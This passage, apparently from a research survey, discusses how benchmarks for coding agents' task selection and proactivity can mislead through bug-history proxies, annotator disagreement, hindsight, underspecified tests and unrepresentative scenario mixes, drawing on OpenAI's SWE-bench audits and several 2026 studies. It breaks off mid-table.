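Historical choices are available only where somebody wrote down the options. An agent that watches a codebase has no such list, and it may need to recognise a goal that nobody has stated. Google tried to recover such goals from a team's bug-fixing history, using 705 bugs and 1,178 code changes from its internal codebases.

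The method groups bugs that are similar in meaning and that engineers filed and fixed at about the same time. Google hypothesizes that such bugs are often symptoms of a single engineering effort. In its example, a cluster of sandbox timeouts, broker configuration failures and unreliable network-isolation tests suggests the goal of making sandboxed execution more reliable. The test is whether an agent can identify such a goal by exploring the code.

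With one round of exploration, the agent found a highly relevant insight, rated 4.5 out of 5 on average. Complex problems were harder. Google measured Hit@5, the rate at which a correct insight appears among the agent's top five recommendations. It rose from 33% with two rounds of exploration to 57% with three. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that a low score may partly reflect limited exploration. Hit@5 also counts a success even when the other four recommendations are useless, though a developer would still have to read them.

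The method assumes that bugs close in time and meaning share a purpose, but a cluster could also form because a new tester joined the team or because the team spent a week clearing old reports. It also assumes that the problems worth raising are the ones that engineers filed and fixed. If an agent notices a serious weakness that nobody filed, the weakness matches no cluster, and the benchmark counts it as a miss.

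*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a record of fixes can leave out. The researchers collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 code repositories on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Coding agents running ten different models then searched the 1 January 2025 code for bugs.

The best configuration found 20.8% of the recorded bugs, and at most 8.1% of the agent's findings in any configuration matched a recorded bug. But a panel of judge models, which had to demonstrate each bug on realistic input, confirmed about 85% of a sample of the findings. A human grader agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings that both had decided.

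Part of the explanation is that maintainers haven't finished fixing the old bugs. From the rate of fixes, Paina and colleagues estimated that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 9,400 of them within five to ten years. If an agent reported exactly those bugs, only 26 to 47% of its reports would match the current record. The rest would count as wrong, although maintainers would eventually fix those bugs too.

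Incomplete records explain only part of the gap. Even measured against ten years of expected fixes, the agents' precision would reach only 21 to 27%, so maintainers would leave more than two thirds of the valid bugs unfixed for a decade. The agents also tended to find different kinds of bug from the ones maintainers fixed. Local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Inputs that the code handled incompletely accounted for 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes.

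Maintainers may not have noticed the bugs the agents found, or they may have decided that the bugs weren't worth the time. The difference matters for task selection because a report of an unnoticed bug could be valuable, while a report of one the team has chosen to live with is an interruption. The record of fixes looks the same in both cases. Since agents in the benchmark are supposed to report every bug they can find, it measures how well they find bugs more than how well they prioritize them.

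One remedy is to score the unrecorded problems separately. *Active-SWE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,663 tasks in which an agent has to find and fix bugs without a bug report. For recorded bugs, it runs the tests that came with the original fix. For any other bug the agent claims to have fixed, the agent must write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A judge model then checks that the tests cover the claimed bugs.

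Counting the agent's own test as evidence gives it credit for a real bug that nobody recorded. But the agent then produces the evidence used to judge it, and a passing test can't show that the fix was a good use of time, so somebody has to ask the team whether it was.

### When several answers are acceptable

Annotators can judge situations that left no trace in any record, including those where the right action was to do nothing, but they will not always agree. Bui and Evangelopoulos recommend that annotators label a reference action at each decision point and also list acceptable alternatives, because developers differ in how much interruption they tolerate and how much detail they want. In the payment example, one developer might want a short notice about the old interface, while another might prefer a question about when the team plans to migrate. A metric that gives partial credit, such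 as Insight Decision Quality, can use this list.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) shows how much people can disagree about the right choice. Three computer-science students labelled its 156 short scenarios about files, calendars, purchases, code and other work. For each scenario, they chose between acting, asking for permission, asking for a missing fact and refusing. All three agreed on 79 scenarios, two agreed on 70, and all three gave different answers on the other seven.

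Researchers often summarise such results with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the annotators' actual disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were distributed at random. As with Cohen's kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The students scored 0.543 on whether to act at all and 0.437 on all four responses. Even on the simpler question, their disagreement was nearly half of what random labels would produce. Pochampally therefore treats the majority label as an informed reference point rather than the truth.

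Pochampally compared each of the three students with the other two and found agreement between 74% and 80%. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, matched the majority on 73.4% of scenarios. A model that scored much higher might have better judgement, or it might only be better at predicting these three students. Changing the reference annotator shifted Claude Sonnet 5's agreement by up to 25.3 points, although the order of the models stayed fairly stable.

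Models and annotators disagreed most clearly about work that nobody had requested. Twelve pairs of scenarios kept the proposed action the same but changed the instruction, for example from moving a meeting to checking the calendar for conflicts. When the instruction no longer covered the action, every model became 78 to 100 percentage points less likely to act. The share of student annotators' votes for acting fell only from 80.6% to 52.8%, and the majority still favoured acting in eight of the twelve cases.

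A benchmark using those labels would penalise a model for not doing something it was never asked to do. Many developers would prefer the cautious model, particularly if the action would change their code. The majority label from only three student annotators may be weak evidence of what those developers want.

Comparing the model's answers with the annotators' vote shares can keep the disagreement visible. Pochampally does this with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the two sets of proportions. If two of three annotators would ask and one would act, a model gets the best possible score by asking in two thirds of its trials. The score works well for measuring how closely a model reflects opinion, but it is an odd target for a working agent, because few developers want one that sometimes asks and sometimes acts in the same situation. A list of acceptable answers avoids this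 problem because an agent can get full credit by consistently choosing any answer on the list.

Pei and colleagues collected only one verdict per response, so how often two annotators would have agreed is unknown. They did have two reviewers audit each of the 400 scenarios before the test, and both reviewers approved 214 of them (53.5%).

Reviewers agreed on whether to approve a scenario 59% of the time. Two people voting at random, each approving 74% of scenarios as the reviewers did overall, would agree about 62% of the time. A model had already screened the scenarios, so the remaining flaws may have been subtle. A third reviewer settled the split votes, and 111 scenarios went back for revision. The audit probably improved the scenarios, but there is little evidence in the votes that the reviewers shared a standard for a sound one.

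Paina and colleagues had a similar problem when they checked their reference bugs. In a sample of 100, a human reviewer rejected 12 and a coding agent rejected 17, but only six bugs were on both lists. They kept the full set because they considered the agreement too weak to justify removing any bugs.

A benchmark should report how well its annotators agreed before discussing their differences, as Tan and colleagues did when their two coders gave the same main reason in 92% of cases. It should also report separately how well annotators agreed on whether to act and on what to do, since they may agree on one but not the other.

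### Judging without hindsight

Annotators who know the outcomes can judge an agent unfairly even when they agree perfectly with each other. Suppose an agent sees 100 similar warnings, each with a 10% chance of pointing to a real fault, and by Horvitz's rule interrupting the developer is worthwhile only when that chance is above 25%. The agent should stay silent every time. About ten of the warnings will still turn out to be real, and an annotator who knows which ones will record ten missed opportunities, even though nothing the agent could see distinguished them from the other 90.

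Bui and Evangelopoulos therefore want annotators to see only the evidence available before the decision. Pei and colleagues followed this rule by showing annotators the events up to that moment, along with what the agent had looked up, what it did and the result. *ProACT* (2026), which concerns assistants in group conversations, applies the rule to a model that drafts the labels. The model's prompt includes the conversation only up to the decision point, with an instruction to choose silence if the evidence is weak or the participants are already sorting out the problem.

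Cutting off the record at the time of the choice may not remove hindsight, because an annotator might remember a well-known outage and a labelling model might have been trained on the project's later history.

Later evidence can show whether a bug was in the code on a given date. Paina and colleagues used fixes from 2025 and 2026 to establish that a bug already existed on 1 January 2025. But whether an agent should have interrupted someone about the bug that day depends on what the agent could have known then and what else the person was doing.

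Bui and Evangelopoulos warn against two shortcuts that ignore this difference. One is to treat every completed task as an opportunity that the agent missed. Suppose a developer speeds up a slow database query on Thursday. Under this shortcut, the agent's silence on Tuesday counts as a mistake. But the developer may have planned the work for weeks, in which case a suggestion would have added nothing, or the first complaint about the query may have arrived only on Thursday morning. An agent that suggested every conceivable job would also score very well on a benchmark built this way.

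The other shortcut is to treat every dismissed alert as wrong. A developer dealing with an outage may dismiss the payment warning because it came at a bad moment, or because they already knew about it. If the benchmark labels the warning as a mistake, it penalises an agent for raising a real deadline and may reward one that never mentions it again. The label should distinguish bad timing from a bad suggestion. Bui and Evangelopoulos would have annotators review decisions logged during normal work and record the best action, the acceptable alternatives and whether the developer's later response changed what the agent should do next time.

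### Is a maintainer's choice only a preference?

Using maintainers' choices avoids recruiting annotators, but a sceptic can say that it replaces the annotators' opinions with the maintainers'. On this view, the winning proposal was just the one a particular maintainer liked that day, and a model that picked another workable proposal made no mistake.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four active maintainers from three projects reviewed patches without knowing who had written them. The patches included 47 that human developers had written and the projects had merged. The maintainers approved only about 68% of these, although on average they judged them to be about 90% of the way to an acceptable change. METR attributes part of the gap to subjective judgement over the final details.

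The reviewers lacked the usual automated checks, and the issues were old. They were also judging task completion, by accepting or rejecting finished code, so 68% isn't an upper limit on scores for the Manager tasks. But it suggests that maintainers would also get some of those tasks wrong.

Another result suggests that closer agreement with maintainers doesn't always lead to better software. Tan and colleagues had SWE-Manager-8B and GPT-5 each combine several model-written proposals into a plan, which a separate coding agent then carried out. The agent resolved 110 of 198 issues with either model's plans, even though SWE-Manager-8B was nine points better at picking the maintainers' choice. This gives only limited support to the sceptic, because the graders only ran tests. Tests may not detect that a patch is hard to maintain or will cause problems later, and maintainers often gave such reasons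 for their choices.

The main argument against calling maintainers' choices arbitrary is that their reasons recur. Three broad concerns, all ordinary engineering considerations, account for 88% of the cases that Tan and colleagues coded. The training result is stronger evidence. Training Qwen3-8B on maintainers' decisions raised its correct picks from 92 to 141 on tasks that were not in its training data. That gain would be very unlikely if the choices were arbitrary.

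It is less certain that the same standards hold across projects. Tan and colleagues drew their corpus from several repositories but report the shares only for the whole sample. All 265 test tasks come from Expensify, so the model may have learned some of that company's habits along with general engineering sense. The coders' 92% agreement measures how consistently two readers understood maintainers' explanations, so it doesn't show whether two maintainers would have made the same choice.

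Researchers could test both doubts by training a model on some projects and evaluating it on others, and by asking a second maintainer to choose among the same proposals without knowing which one the first chose. METR already divides the agents' approval rates by the 68% approval rate of human patches, and a selection benchmark could similarly divide its scores by the second maintainer's. If the two maintainers choose differently and both can defend their choice, the benchmark should accept either answer.

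## What happens when a scenario omits something the agent needs to know?

A correct reference action can still be unfair if it depends on a fact the agent could not have learned. Most of the evidence about this problem comes from task completion, where hidden tests take the place of the reference action. A developer usually writes these tests to confirm one particular fix. When a benchmark reuses them to grade other fixes, any assumption the developer made can become a requirement that nobody told the agent about.

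### Four defects

The names for these faults come from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which is a harder successor to SWE-bench.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce an implementation detail that the prompt doesn't mention, so correct solutions fail | Too low |
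| Underspecified prompt | The prompt leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce and that the agent couldn't reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass | Too high |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Usually too low |

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example of an overly strict test from Django, a framework for building websites. A date field crashes when someone submits a very large year, and the issue asks only that it stop crashing. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A developer could sensibly return the submitted values instead, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but that fix would fail the test.

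The prompt can also leave out part of the work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task based on a developer's fixes for three issues with one function in SymPy, a Python mathematics library. The task description mentions only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described issue and failed because of the other two.

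Tests with low coverage can pass code that doesn't do what was requested. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, describes a request to let people register on a forum with only an invitation token and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so neither checks whether registration works without one.

A scenario can hide its tests and still be fair. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes hidden tests from hidden requirements. If the specification says that a program must read any valid JSON file, the grader can fairly use one that the agent has never seen. But if the specification asks for JSON and CSV and the grader also tests YAML, the agent can fail a requirement that the specification left out.

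### OpenAI's two audits

SWE-bench Verified was meant to solve this problem. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented the result as a more reliable test of whether models can solve real software issues. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

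OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July it audited SWE-Bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the recommendation had lasted five months.

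| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Which tasks OpenAI reviewed closely | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 286 that an automated filter flagged |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 249 by the engineers, 200 by an agent-assisted review |
| Faulty tasks as a share of the whole set | 16% | 34% and 27% |

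The usual headline figure for SWE-bench Verified, 59.4%, is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 audited. Those were hard tasks, where faults are most likely to turn up. Across all 500 tasks, the share is at least about 16%, since the audit didn't cover the other 362. Even that minimum is well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. Of the 82 faulty tasks, 49 had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention, and seven had other problems.

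The February audit also showed that a missing detail doesn't hurt every agent equally. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered Django adding this parameter around version 4.1. An agent that relied only on the issue would probably have failed, so the task favored agents that had seen the project's later history.

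For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI first ran an automated filter over the prompts, the tests and models' attempts. The 286 tasks it flagged went through two reviews. In the agent-assisted review, AI agents with access to the code ran tests, read nearby files and studied why models had failed. They had to distinguish ordinary ambiguity, which a developer could resolve by looking at the surrounding code, from missing information. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision.

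The engineers received training on the four defects and worked separately. Each formed a judgement from the problem statement, the tests and the original fix before seeing the filter's analysis. Disagreements and uncertain cases went to further review. OpenAI summarised the two counts as about 30% of the benchmark.

Both counts could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. Low-coverage tests are especially easy to miss this way, because if every model passes a task with an incomplete fix, there are no failures to investigate. Even among the flagged tasks, the two reviews differed most on low coverage. It was the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review.

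The independent audit, which sampled tasks at random, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. The audit was small, but Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in SWE-bench Verified. In *SWE-ABS*, they wrote additional tests for the benchmark and reran 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 19.78% of them, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The same benchmark can therefore give agents too little credit on some tasks and too much on others. A later section works out the effect on the overall score.

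Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for publishing its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other researchers can't check OpenAI's judgements or rescore their own agents on the tasks that passed.

### The cost of one missing name

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, uses the term "specification-oracle gap" for a mismatch between what a task's description states and what its tests require. In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides if an output is correct. To find these gaps without asking engineers to read every task, Ding built a static audit, a program that examines code without running it. The audit lists the names, file paths and exact values that each scored test depends on and classifies each one. On examples not used to develop it, the audit had a precision of 89.2% and a recall of 92.9%, so roughly one in ten of the problems it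 reported was a false alarm, and it missed about one in fourteen real problems.

Ding applied it to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of 98 development stages, called milestones, from seven open-source projects. The specifications average 1,348 words, far more than a typical bug report. Even so, 25 of the 98 milestones had at least one test that depended on a name or path that the specification didn't state and the agent couldn't infer.

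Ding then looked at 35 published runs. The parts of a project that contained such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. This doesn't prove that the missing names caused the extra failures, because those parts may have been harder in other ways. For more direct evidence, Ding withheld a single hidden name from the reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests for that part of the project no longer compiled, so an agent could write everything else correctly and get no credit for it.

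The failure rate was 48.4% even without a gap, so agents also fail for ordinary reasons. The ranking of the agents was robust to removing the affected tests, but those tests shifted scores within individual projects and favoured agents that reproduced the original names. A buyer comparing two agents might therefore make the same decision with or without them, but including them would give the wrong answer to someone who wanted to know how much of the work an agent can do.

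Results from four other benchmarks suggest that gaps depend heavily on how designers write the specifications. A third or more of the tasks had a gap when designers used release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none did when designers screened the tasks or wrote them to match the tests.

Finding a gap in a scenario doesn't show that an agent's failed solution was otherwise correct. Aggarwal and Hu investigated whether such solutions were correct by loosening the tests. They first had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge whether every reasonable fix would pass a task's tests, and they flagged the task only if both models judged that some would fail. On tasks where they already had good evidence of whether the tests were too strict, this method caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified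 and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro.

A model then relaxed the tests for the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The relaxed tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on the original fix. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change, 61% passed the relaxed tests.

Loosening a good test also lets more patches pass, so Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. The 61% must therefore also include some wrong patches, and Aggarwal and Hu treat the resulting gains in score as an upper limit.

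Their 35% for SWE-Bench Pro is slightly higher than OpenAI's figures, even though they counted only strict tests and OpenAI counted four kinds of defect. They flag tasks more readily, since one reasonable fix that fails is enough, even if most developers would pass. Their judges also couldn't see the repository, where existing code might have supplied the missing detail, and they had no reliable set of sound SWE-Bench Pro tasks for measuring false alarms.

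### A deadline that only the grader knows

All of this evidence concerns task completion, but the same defect can also affect task selection. In a hypothetical example, a coding agent has two open tickets. One is for a bug that stops some customers from logging in on older phones, and the other is for a new column in the monthly sales export. Neither ticket has a due date, and the agent has nobody to ask. It starts with the login bug.

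The scenario's author imagined a finance team that needs the export by Monday afternoon and chose "export first" as the reference action, but mentioned the deadline only in the grading notes. An agent that starts with another task gets no credit, although most engineers with the same information would probably do the same.

This is an underspecified prompt in a test of task selection, and the other three defects have counterparts too:

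- **Overly strict grading:** two orders of work are equally sensible, but the grader accepts only one.
- **Low coverage:** the grader checks only which ticket the agent opened, so an agent that always takes the top ticket on the list can get full credit.
- **Misleading prompt:** the export ticket has a "low priority" label, but the reference action treats it as urgent.

In Ding's experiment, withholding a name stopped the tests from compiling almost every time, and a task that every agent fails is easy to notice. When a missing fact distorts a selection score, the problem can be harder to notice. With two tickets, an agent that chooses at random gets the "right" answer half the time, while an agent that weighs the evidence will usually pick the login bug and be marked wrong. A benchmark with many such scenarios could rank careless agents above careful ones, and a 50% pass rate would not look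 suspicious.

Designers can add the missing fact and rerun the agents, since they can't loosen a test and rerun old patches here. For coding tasks, Aggarwal and Hu similarly suggest adding the missing requirement to the specification and measuring how much agents improve. In the example, the designer would put the deadline in the export ticket. If agents switch to the export, the original score mostly reflected the missing deadline. If they still start with the login bug, they may prioritize poorly, or they may rank locked-out customers above a late report, in which case the designer should reconsider the reference action.

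No benchmark of task selection seems to have had an audit like OpenAI's, so nobody can say how common the problem is. Ding's comparison of benchmarks gives some idea of where to look for it. A designer might have a language model condense months of tickets and chat into a short scenario, and the summary could easily drop the one message that made the reference action right. Because the designer has read the full history, they may not notice the omission.

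### When missing information is the point

Some test designers leave information out on purpose. An agent that chooses its own tasks will often have incomplete information. A good one should notice this and look for the answer, ask someone or wait, and a benchmark that stated every deadline couldn't test whether it does.

Whether the omission is fair depends on where the missing fact is and what the agent can do about it. The next table shows this for the two tickets.

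| Where the export deadline is | What the agent can do | A fair reference action |
|---|---|---|
| In the team calendar | Look it up | Start the export |
| In the manager's head | Ask the manager | Ask whether either ticket is urgent |
| Not decided yet, but the finance team will announce it on Wednesday | Start other work and watch for news | Start the login bug, then reconsider on Wednesday |
| Only in the grading notes | Nothing | Start the login bug, or accept either order |

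In the first three rows, the agent lacks the same fact as in the last row, but it can respond sensibly and the grader gives credit for doing so. The payment example from the first section is like the third row, since the agent has to wait for evidence that doesn't exist yet.

If a scenario deliberately omits a fact, the scoring has to allow the agent to ask for it. Suppose the manager knows about the deadline and would answer a question, but the grader gives credit only for starting the export. This test would be unfair, because an agent that asks first would score zero even though asking was the only reliable way to learn about the deadline.

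The second row also needs to give the agent some reason to ask. If nothing suggests that the export might be urgent, an agent that asks about it would have to ask about every ticket, and the manager would soon tire of the questions. The ticket could mention that the finance director requested the column, which hints at urgency without giving the date. The scenario should leave the agent moderately unsure, so that asking is the best choice under Horvitz's rule.

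*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents software and database tasks that are each missing three to five pieces of information, called blockers, which people have checked. The agent discovers the blockers as it works and must ask a separate question to resolve each one. The benchmark tests whether the agent knows when to stop and ask, but not how it ranks competing jobs, because the task has already been chosen for it.

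The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines recall, the share of blockers the agent asks about, with precision, the share of its questions that address a blocker. If a task has four blockers, an agent that asks ten questions and covers all four has a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%, which an ordinary F1 calculation combines into a score of 0.57. An agent that asks three good questions and misses one blocker has a recall of 75% and a precision of 100%, for a score of 0.86. If the benchmark counted only the blockers found, the agent that asked ten questions would score higher.

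*LHAW* (2026) removes information from complete tasks, so its designers know exactly what is missing. This also helps graders recognise bad questions. The grading instructions flag an agent that repeats itself, asks about something already in the prompt, or asks at least three questions and gains little from the answers. When an omission is accidental, nobody has a record of what is missing, and a grader could easily mistake a good question for an unnecessary one.

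Agents often don't ask for missing information even when they can. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions for each of three models, in which the agent had deliberately incomplete office tasks and a tool for questioning the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These models are no longer the latest, and the tasks were general office work, so the rates may not hold for today's coding agents. A session without a question also isn't necessarily a failure, because the agent may have worked out the missing detail itself.

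When they did ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question on average 43% of the way through the session, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. In the two-ticket example, an agent could ask about deadlines only after spending half the morning on the login bug. A test that records only whether the agent asked would give it full credit. The scenario's author should also record when the agent could first have seen that something was missing, because whether it deserves full credit depends on that.

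### How much should an agent be expected to work out?

A scenario can reasonably omit a detail that the agent could find for itself. Developers deal with incomplete requests all the time, so a capable agent should arguably cope with them too, and adding every missing detail would test whether it follows instructions instead of testing its judgement. For example, an agent that ignores an available team calendar has made a mistake, even if the ticket didn't tell it to look there.

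A scenario shouldn't grade an agent on a fact that exists only in the grading notes. OpenAI points out that the original issues used in SWE-bench were written for collaboration, often through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. A developer who didn't know what to return for an invalid date could ask, or revise the code after review. The agent gets only the issue and the code, and can't consult a maintainer. Grading it on details that came out of a human conversation holds it to a stricter standard than the original developer faced.

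A low pass rate doesn't show whether a scenario is difficult or broken, so designers need a more direct check. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three models from different companies judge whether the specification would give a competent engineer all the publicly relevant behaviour needed to pass the hidden tests, without dictating how to write the code. The models see the specification, the code and the tests, but not the original fix. The benchmark accepts a specification only if all three judge that it would.

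Of the benchmark's 4,404 specifications, 575 passed review even though no blind attempt had solved them. The designers call these "hard but fair". Deleting every task that agents failed would have removed them and made the benchmark easier.

*BOBA* acknowledges a weakness in this method, which is that the writers and the reviewers had both seen the hidden tests. A requirement can seem obvious to someone who already knows it. The risk may be greater for task selection, because a reviewer who knows about the finance team's deadline will find it natural to start with the export. A designer could instead show reviewers only what the agent can see or look up, and ask them what they would do next and what they would want to know first. If several choose the login bug and none asks about the export, the scenario probably omits something its author took for granted.

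## How does the selection of scenarios bias the score?

A set of scenarios can produce a misleading score even if each one states everything the agent needs and has a sensible reference action. The score is an average, so it depends on which situations the set includes. An agent that does well on a hundred urgent alerts may do badly in an ordinary week, when it should stay silent most of the time.

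Four terms from survey statistics help show where the bias enters. The target population is all the decision points that the score is supposed to describe, such as every moment in a working month when an agent watching one team's repository could speak up. The sampling frame is the pool that the scenarios come from, such as that team's closed tickets. A filter is a rule that removes candidates from the pool, for example by dropping every ticket without tests. The base rate is the share of decision points at which a given action is right.

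Sampling scenarios only from closed tickets leaves out every moment when nothing needed doing. Dropping tickets without tests may leave the tidier and easier ones. Adding more scenarios chosen the same way reduces random error but doesn't fix either problem.

### SWE-bench Verified as a sampling frame

*Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) compares harnesses on a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and lists the subset's make-up next to that of the full benchmark.

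| | SWE-bench Verified | Subset |
|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 33 |
| SymPy | 75 | 11 |
| Ten other Python projects | 194 | 56 |
| Rated under 15 minutes | 194 | 35 |
| Rated 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 56 |
| Rated 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 9 |
| Rated over 4 hours | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 100 |

Django supplies 46% of the benchmark's tasks. The official ratings put 455 of the 500 tasks at under an hour's work and only three at more than four hours. An agent that fails all three loses 0.6 percentage points from its score.

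Zhao and colleagues wanted their subset to cover all the projects, so they first spread their draws across repositories and then filled the remaining places in proportion to the full benchmark. That suits their purpose, but it changes what an average score means. An agent that solves 80% of Django tasks and 50% of the others would score about 64% on the full benchmark and 60% on a sample with the subset's mix. A team that doesn't use Django should expect something closer to 50%, if its work resembles the other projects at all.

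These are task-completion figures. For task selection the frame is even narrower, because changing the code is always the right response.

### How the base rate can reverse a ranking

Suppose a benchmark scores only whether the agent was right to act or to stay silent. If $b$ is the share of decision points that call for action, $r_{\text{act}}$ the agent's accuracy at those points and $r_{\text{silent}}$ its accuracy at the rest, its overall accuracy is

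$$b\,r_{\text{act}} + (1-b)\,r_{\text{silent}}$$

In a hypothetical example, agent A is right at 90% of the points that call for action and 60% of those that call for silence. Agent B is right at 60% and 90%, respectively.

| Share of points that call for action | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84% | 66% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 5% | 61.5% | 88.5% |

A benchmark made mostly of alerts and bug reports might look like the top row. If the agent runs all day in a real project, the bottom row could be more realistic. A team that picked the agent with the best score on the alert-heavy benchmark would then get the one that is wrong more often in use.

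In 1,000 decision points at the 5% rate, an agent should act at 50 and stay silent at 950. Agent A catches 45 of the 50 opportunities but makes 380 false interruptions, so about one in nine of its messages is useful. Agent B catches 30 opportunities and makes 95 false interruptions, so roughly one in four of its messages is useful.

Agent A could still be the better choice for some teams. Its 15 extra catches come with 285 extra interruptions, or 19 for each catch, so it is the better choice if one missed opportunity does more harm than 19 needless interruptions. That might be true of security holes in a payment system, but it is unlikely for untidy comments.

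The example assumes that each agent's two accuracy rates stay the same as the mix changes, but real agents' rates may change. Silence is harder to get right just after a harmless alert than on an afternoon when nothing has happened. If all the silent points in a test come from false alarms, agent A's 60% may be lower than its accuracy on silent points in the field. Test designers therefore need to know both how often silence is right in the field and what kinds of silent moment occur there.

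### What developers ask agents to do

To copy the mix of tasks in the field, a designer first has to measure it. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) analysed about 14,000 user messages from 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent inside JetBrains programming tools. A language model sorted each message into one of 16 types, such as fixing a bug, planning a change or explaining code, and then sorted the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro the same way.

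| Type of request | SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Messages in JetBrains sessions |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fix | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Everything else | 6.2% | 55.2% |

The labels are rough. When three models sorted the same 100 sessions, pairs of models agreed on about 76% of the labels on average, and there was no human-labelled set to check them against. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 6% and 55%, but they could easily shift the smaller categories.

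The October 2026 study also covered three public collections of coding sessions, each with a different mix of tasks. SpecStory was the closest to the JetBrains sessions but had more planning. DataClaw was largely requests to run things and short operational instructions, and SWE-chat was mostly running commands and planning. Slinko and colleagues conclude that "there is no universal realistic coding-agent benchmark" and that designers should say whose work a benchmark represents and measure that work.

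The mix also depends on which sessions the researchers keep. About 51% of the JetBrains sessions have a single user message and 33% have at least three. Slinko and colleagues chose the longer sessions as their target because they were studying interaction. To measure how closely a benchmark matches a target, they use a score from 0 to 100:

$$100\,(S_L\,S_T\,S_R)^{1/3}$$

$S_L$, $S_T$ and $S_R$ compare the benchmark with the target on session lengths, types of request and the order of those types. Each is 1 if the two distributions are the same and 0 if they don't overlap.

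SWE-Bench Pro gives the agent one message per task, but every session in the target has more than one. $S_L$ is therefore 0, which makes the whole score 0. If the researchers had kept every session, the benchmark would have matched the length of about half of them.

Splitting each issue into three messages raised the score to 59.6, and adding questions about the code raised it to 77.8. Planning, reviewing and refactoring were still missing. Slinko and colleagues had no way to add such requests and check the responses automatically, and for planning and review it is unclear how anyone could. The mix of requests in a benchmark can therefore depend on what its graders can check, even if nobody meant to exclude the rest. Slinko and colleagues recommend listing such gaps openly instead of filling them with requests that nobody can grade.

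These figures don't provide a base rate for task selection because every message in the data is a request, sent after a developer had already decided that something needed doing. The data doesn't include times when the agent should have stayed silent.

### The same label can cover different work

Designers could try to avoid measuring the mix by picking a benchmark whose label fits, such as "feature implementation". Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, tested whether such labels are reliable. They examined 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks and ran six combinations of model and harness on each task, for 14,922 runs.

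They compared the reference solutions in three ways. Spread describes how widely a change reaches across files and directories. Centrality describes how connected, complex and frequently edited the affected code is. Novelty is the share of changed lines that are additions:

$$\text{Novelty} = \frac{\text{lines added}}{\text{lines added} + \text{lines deleted}}$$

A patch that adds 90 lines and deletes 10 has a novelty of 0.9.

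In the September 2026 study, every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite, which both consist mainly of bug fixes, differed on all three. The other three benchmarks all test feature implementation, but their tasks were obtained in very different ways.

| Benchmark | Where the tasks come from | Effect on the reference changes |
|---|---|---|
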